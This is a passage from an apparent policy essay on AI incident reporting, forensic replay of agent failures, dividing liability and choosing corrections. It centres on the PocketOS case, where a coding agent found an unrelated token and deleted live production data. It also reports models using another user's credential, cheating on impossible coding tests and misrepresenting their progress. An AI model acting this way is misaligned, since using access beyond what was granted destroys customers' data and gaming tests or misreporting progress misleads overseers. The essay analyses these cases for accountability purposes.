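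Reputation matters most where customers can't compare suppliers. If one developer publishes its incidents and its rivals don't, buyers may conclude that its models are more dangerous than theirs. Voluntary reporting then puts the companies that look hardest for incidents at a disadvantage. Requiring every developer to report would remove much of that disadvantage.

### Protecting those who report

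Aviation has the best-known system for sharing reports of anomalies across organizations. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the warning to other airlines. In 1976, NASA began running a system that collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics and removes their names. Part of the system's appeal is that NASA has no power to punish anybody. The FAA, which does, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

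In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want NIST to run an anonymized database for AI on this model, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. They also cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice records and turned them into advice that helped reduce deaths sharply. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and needs such data, though that doesn't make the proposal bad.

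NASA's system protects individuals, but most AI reports would come from organizations. The FAA's voluntary disclosure program is a closer precedent. It lets an airline avoid a fine if it reports a violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation and corrects the cause. In 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that 46 of its aircraft had missed required inspections for cracks, then kept flying some of them for days with an FAA supervisor's consent. It later agreed to pay $7.5 million. To qualify for protection, an AI company should likewise have to stop the harm as well as report it, for instance by switching off automatic closures.

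Existing proposals protect reports in different ways. Warner's bill would keep submissions from public release and preserve a company's legal privileges, but it would not bar the use of a company's own records in court. The Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on a software vendor's website. Limiting regulatory liability would not protect these companies from private lawsuits.

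US device law goes further for hospitals. Private parties generally can't use a hospital's report in a civil suit unless the hospital knew it was false. Hospitals still report little, which suggests that legal protection alone has a modest effect. The protection also does little harm to victims, because they can still obtain the underlying medical records. An AI law could copy this by shielding the report while leaving the logs, test results and messages available to a court. Shielding those as well would deprive the benefits claimants of the only evidence they could use.

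### Penalties, and a duty on both sides

Suppose reporting a fault would cost an integrator $250,000 in claims. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the fault comes out anyway, and it then owes the $250,000 plus a fine for staying silent. Reporting is cheaper on average only if the fine exceeds $1 million. If the agency has its own duty to report, and this raises the chance of exposure to 60%, a fine of about $167,000 is enough. Without the agency's duty, protection that halves the cost of an early report would reduce the necessary fine to $375,000. With both measures, reporting is cheaper even if there is no fine.

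These figures shouldn't be read as recommended penalties, because real companies also consider their customers and their consciences. But the figures do suggest that penalties can be much lower when a second party may also report the anomaly. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may be enough when someone else is likely to report, but too small for a large developer that is the only one to know.

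Penalties work best against companies that know about an incident and hide it. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging, which shows that a report can meet a deadline and still mislead. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the crash. This hurt the company far more than the $1.5 million penalty it later paid to the agency and the $500,000 criminal fine.

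A penalty for late reporting can backfire when the delay comes from a company not knowing about the anomaly. If the deadline runs from discovery, as the RISE Act's deadline for failure modes does, companies have a reason not to look. Regulators could start the deadline when a company with reasonable monitoring would have noticed the anomaly, but they would then have to argue about what reasonable monitoring is. It is simpler to require the monitoring separately and apply the reporting deadline to what it finds. In the Philadelphia case, most of the improvement would have had to come from finding the tip sooner.

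Requiring both developers and deployers to report produces duplicates, and small agencies may send poor reports. The US road safety agency already collects crash reports on automated vehicles from both manufacturers and operators, and it warns that one crash may appear in its data more than once. Duplicates complicate the statistics, but officials can merge two reports more easily than they can recover one that nobody sent. An exception like the FAA's could reduce the paperwork by excusing a party that has confirmed the other's report.

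An agency's initial reporting duty should be light. Within a day of suspecting a pattern, it could send the integrator the dates, the number of cases found so far, and one failed case with the names removed, without explaining the cause. The integrator would pass this to the developer and to other agencies using the product, and each company would report separately to the authorities if the harm was serious. If an agency had to explain the fault before reporting it, it would usually wait for the integrator to investigate, but the integrator can't start until someone tells it that claims are closing.

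## Tracing the cause and correcting the fault

When the integrator learns that claims are closing wrongly, it has to find out why before anyone can decide who should repair what. Meanwhile, the agency should stop the harm, preferably without disturbing the evidence. Revoking the agent's permission to close claims takes minutes and leaves everything else in place, whereas reinstalling the product might erase the logs. Asking the agent to undo its own work is also risky. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account of a deletion at the cloud company Railway, Abdelwahab observes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, sometimes making things worse.

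### From the evidence to a replay

Each party holds part of the evidence and should preserve it at once, along with the exact model version. Anthropic's server faults in 2025 showed that a version's name is not quite enough to identify what ran, so the parties should also record when each request ran and on whose cloud service. The integrator should ask the developer in writing to keep the version available and suspend routine deletion of the logs. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, which would give policyholders a financial reason to preserve evidence early. They also suggest that insurers approve specialist response firms in advance, which would help a small agency with no investigators of its own.

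The investigators then reconstruct what the agent did from its tool calls and the database changes. For each action, they need to know what the agent had read, which permission it used and whether a written limit forbade the action. In the benefits case, this timeline would show that the wrongful closures began with the update and that many involved phone photographs. But the agency began accepting photographs at about the same time, so the timeline alone can't separate the effects of the two changes.

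Investigators can separate the possible causes by replaying the case. They build a copy of the system, give it the same case and change one factor at a time, such as the model version, a line of instructions or a permission. They have to run each configuration many times because a model can act differently on identical input.

Anthropic used a similar method in early 2026 to compare Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It took conversations in which two other Claude models had misbehaved, had each Opus model redo the response five times, and counted how often the misbehavior recurred. If a model asks the user a question at the point where the original model acted, nobody can score that run, so a change in how readily models ask questions or use tools can bias the result.

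The answer can also depend on how the investigators collect their cases. Opus 4.6 misrepresented its progress on tasks less often than Opus 4.5 in the reruns, but more often in a live comparison of conversations that users had rated or software had flagged. One possible reason is that a rerun starts from a situation another model created, so it shows how a model behaves in that situation but not how often the model would get into it.

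### Two causes and 183% of the blame

Suppose a software company's coding agent deletes live customer data during a routine task. The developer had recently updated the model, and the company had given the agent a credential that worked on both its live and test systems. Investigators test the old and updated models, each with the original permissions and with "narrow" permissions that cover only the test system. They rerun the task 200 times for each of the four combinations.

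| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Broad permissions | 2 failures (1%) | 18 failures (9%) |
| Narrow permissions | 0 failures (0%) | 1 failure (0.5%) |

With broad permissions, the update raised the failure rate from 1% to 9%. If the two versions were equally dangerous, a gap that wide would occur by chance in fewer than one experiment in 1,000. With the new model, narrow permissions cut the rate from 9% to 0.5%. In the one remaining failure, the agent found and used another credential on the machine. The difference between no failures and one failure could easily be chance.

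These results do not convert directly into percentages of blame, because most of the failures needed both the new model and the broad permissions. About 16 of the 18 failures (89%) would not have happened with the old model, and about 17 (94%) would not have happened with narrow permissions. The two percentages add up to 183% because failures that needed both conditions are counted twice.

Adding the causes one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the order. Broadening the old model's narrow permissions raises the rate to 1%, and the update then raises it to 9%, so the update appears to contribute eight of the nine percentage points. If the update comes first, it contributes half a point and the permissions contribute eight and a half. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, assigns 47% to the update and 53% to the permissions. But those percentages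 don't depend on whether narrowing the permissions would have taken five minutes or made the agent useless.

Anthropic's results show a similar pattern in tests that gave models impossible coding tasks and measured how often they cheated instead of giving up. Opus 4.6 cheated 50% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 cheated 30% of the time, but both cheated 23% of the time when the instructions discouraged it. An investigator who tested the models only with those instructions would conclude that the deploying company's choice between them made no difference.

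To divide the loss fairly, the parties need facts that a replay can't provide, including what each precaution would have cost and what each party knew and had promised. If the developer had warned that the new version would use any credential it found, and the company could have narrowed its permissions in five minutes, the company should bear most of the loss. If the integrator told customers in its manual to grant broad access, the company has a much better case for bearing less. And if the developer skipped a cheap test that would have revealed the jump to 9%, it should pay a substantial share even though narrow permissions would have prevented nearly all the failures.

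### The PocketOS deletion

A real deletion much like this one happened on Friday, April 24, 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the customer's account. Jer Crane, who wrote it, is the founder of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. An agent from the coding company Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of PocketOS's system when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

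To do this, the agent looked for a token, a digital key that lets software use a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also let its holder delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single command, and within nine seconds the live database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

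Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Crane's first post had already quoted a reply from Cooper, so it isn't clear why the data wasn't recovered until Sunday. Most of the delay seems to have come from getting the request to someone who could act on it.

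When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treated this as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An angry customer who asks for an explanation may get an apology whatever the real cause was. Investigators could still use the reply as a hypothesis and test it by replaying the task with the volume clearly labeled as live, to see whether the agent still deletes it.

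The behavior was anomalous. The agent's instructions, as it quoted them, barred destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, unless the user explicitly requested them. A fair reader would have inferred that deleting a database was also prohibited.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 had already reported similar behavior, though. During internal use, the model needed to log in to the code-hosting service GitHub, found a token that it knew belonged to another user, and used it. Anthropic also used software to monitor about 10% of the model's actions in internal coding work and found occasional incidents of the same kind. This warning was specific, and Cursor could have responded by blocking the agent from using credentials that nobody had given it. A small customer like PocketOS was less likely to read the card.

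Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility to a later article. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it noted that it had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

| | What it could have done | What it said | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (developer) | Trained the model to ask before using a credential it had found | Described the tendency before the incident; no response seen by Tom's Hardware | Nothing announced by then |
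| Cursor (integrator) | Blocked destructive commands in software until a person approved them | No response seen by Tom's Hardware | Nothing announced by then |
| Railway (cloud provider) | Delayed deletions or required confirmation; made the token's powers obvious | Its system had honored a valid request, but the token gave more access than the work required | Put a 48-hour delay on deletions; delayed deletion of backups; promised to make token choices clearer |
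| PocketOS (customer) | Kept the token away from the agent; stored a recent backup elsewhere | It had not known what the token could do | Restored its data; agreed to work with Railway on better tools |

Crane and Railway gave different accounts of the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited powers. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but its process for creating tokens didn't make that option obvious. Those limits don't restrict what an agent can do within the project or environment. In the Railway user forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token, and another user replied that Railway had none.

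They also disagreed about the backups. Crane pointed to a statement in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway replied that the command had made the backups look unavailable, and that the company also kept disaster-recovery copies at another site. If PocketOS had known this on Saturday, its customers might have avoided some of the reconstruction.

Agents from other suppliers, and newer models, have caused similar losses. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports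 that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These cases support Crane's argument that companies should enforce limits in the systems an agent connects to, since a better model or stricter instructions may not be enough.

### Choosing a correction

The available corrections differ most in speed and in how many customers they protect. The times in the table are rough estimates.

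| Correction | Who can carry it out | Speed | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the permissions | Deploying organization; also the integrator or cloud provider, through default settings | Minutes to hours | One customer, or all of them if the default changes | The agent can't finish some legitimate tasks |
| Add an approval step | Deploying organization, or the integrator if the product lacks one | Hours to days | One customer or one product | Staff time, and a risk that people approve by reflex |
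| Return to an earlier version | Integrator, if the developer still offers the version; developer, for everyone | Hours to a day | Everyone who switches back | Old faults return, including security flaws |
| Retrain the model | Developer | Weeks to months | Every customer who adopts the new version | New faults, and another round of tests |
| Withdraw the system | Any of the three, for the part it controls | Minutes | Everyone that party serves | Work stops unless people can take over |

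The parties will usually need a quick correction first and a broader one later. In the replay example, narrowing the permissions would leave about 5 failures in 1,000 runs, and returning to the old model would leave about 10. The company could narrow its permissions within the hour, but every other customer with broad permissions would still face a 9% failure rate until the developer acted.

Changing the system instructions is quick too, but may reach fewer people than it appears to. The system card for Mythos 5 reports that Anthropic had largely dealt with some weaknesses in child safety by changing the instructions in its own Claude app, and was working on them in the training of future models. An integrator writes its own instructions for its product, so the change to the Claude app wouldn't protect its customers.

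Instructions also work better in some settings than in others. In coding tests, telling Opus 4.6 to check with the user when uncertain made it noticeably safer. But when it operated ordinary programs through a graphical interface, it often worked around obstacles without permission, even when the instructions discouraged this.

Retraining changes the model itself, but one behavior can improve while another gets worse. In tests that included deleting storage volumes, Anthropic found Opus 4.6 more cautious than Opus 4.5 about destructive actions in coding work. It also found Opus 4.6 more likely to take unapproved shortcuts in the graphical interface. Opus 4.6 was the model that deleted PocketOS's database, so a better average score is weak evidence that a particular failure won't recur.

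The party that can act fastest should act first and settle who pays afterwards, because the harm continues while the parties argue about money. American contract law generally lets the victim of a breach recover what it reasonably spent to limit the damage. A liability cap may reduce that amount, and a warranty helps only if it covers the correction.

Narrowing permissions is cheap, and the deploying organization should pay for it if it had granted more access than the task required. The supplier should pay if the product needed the broad access or if the supplier had obscured how far the access went. An approval step takes staff time every day. When a customer adds one only because of a faulty update, the supplier should pay for those hours until it has repaired the fault, which also gives it a reason to work quickly. The benefits agency couldn't fairly claim the cost of restoring the caseworker's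 sign-off, because it should have kept that precaution.

The developer should pay to retrain the model and to keep earlier versions available, because both serve every customer. If the system has to be withdrawn, the party at fault should pay for the extra manual work. The agency should still pay to keep enough trained staff to do that work, since it would need them in a power failure too.

### When an urgent fix changes a tested system

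Railway's own fix changed a system that its customers relied on. As Abdelwahab explains, automated scripts had depended on Railway carrying out their commands at once. A week after the deletion, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that deletions sent this way would become final only after 48 hours. A customer that had promised to erase personal data the same day might now be unable to do so. Few customers are likely to object, because the change made one action reversible and left the others unchanged. A model update is harder to accept because nobody can list everything it changes.

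The developer may have a good reason not to wait, such as an attack already in progress. But the buyer may have spent months testing the current version, and may even need official approval for any change, as the federal rule on modifications requires. The decision depends largely on how long a new test takes. Suppose a flaw in a bank's agent has a 2% chance of being exploited each day, and an attack would cost $500,000. Each day of waiting then costs $10,000 on average. Installing the fix untested has a 5% chance of causing $40,000 of errors, or $2,000 on average. The bank should install the fix immediately if a test that would catch those errors takes a day, but should test first if it takes two hours, because waiting would then cost only about $830.

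The bank can keep a set of test cases and a copy of its system ready so that it can retest quickly. Suppose its current version fails 1% of the time. It could run the fixed version 100 times and reject it after four or more failures. That rule would catch a version that fails 9% of the time in about 98% of tests, and would wrongly reject one that still fails 1% of the time in about 2%. If software can check the outcomes, such as whether the live data still exists, the test could take less than an hour. The test would not reveal rare faults, so the bank should follow it with a longer one.

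The contract can also define emergency changes that the supplier may make without asking. The safest are those that block a dangerous tool or make an action reversible. The supplier should have to tell the buyer within hours what it changed and why, and reverse the change after, say, 14 days unless the buyer accepts it. Because even a restriction can do harm, the contract should also list functions the supplier may not remove without the buyer's consent. For example, claimants would be worse off if an emergency fix stopped the benefits agent from passing documents to a caseworker.

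Running two versions in parallel gives the buyer more time to adapt. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped letting integrators write the beginning of the model's answer for it to continue, because people had used this function to get earlier models to misbehave. Earlier models kept the function, so an integrator that used it for something harmless, such as forcing answers into a fixed format, could stay on one of them while rewriting its product. But the old version keeps the weakness the developer wanted to remove, so a buyer that stays on it should narrow the agent's permissions until it switches. The developer should set an end date so that it doesn't have to maintain unsafe versions forever.

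Where possible, developers should release even urgent fixes in stages, starting with the customers most exposed to the flaw. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a hasty fix from one of them could cause the same new fault in thousands of organizations at once.

The developer should pay for the retesting its fix requires, and for harm from changes outside the agreed emergency list. For changes on the list, it should be liable only if it was careless given the time available, because a developer that had to pay for every side effect might leave a dangerous flaw unfixed while it ran more tests. A private buyer, like a government, should bear the losses that result if it rejects a tested fix after a clear warning.
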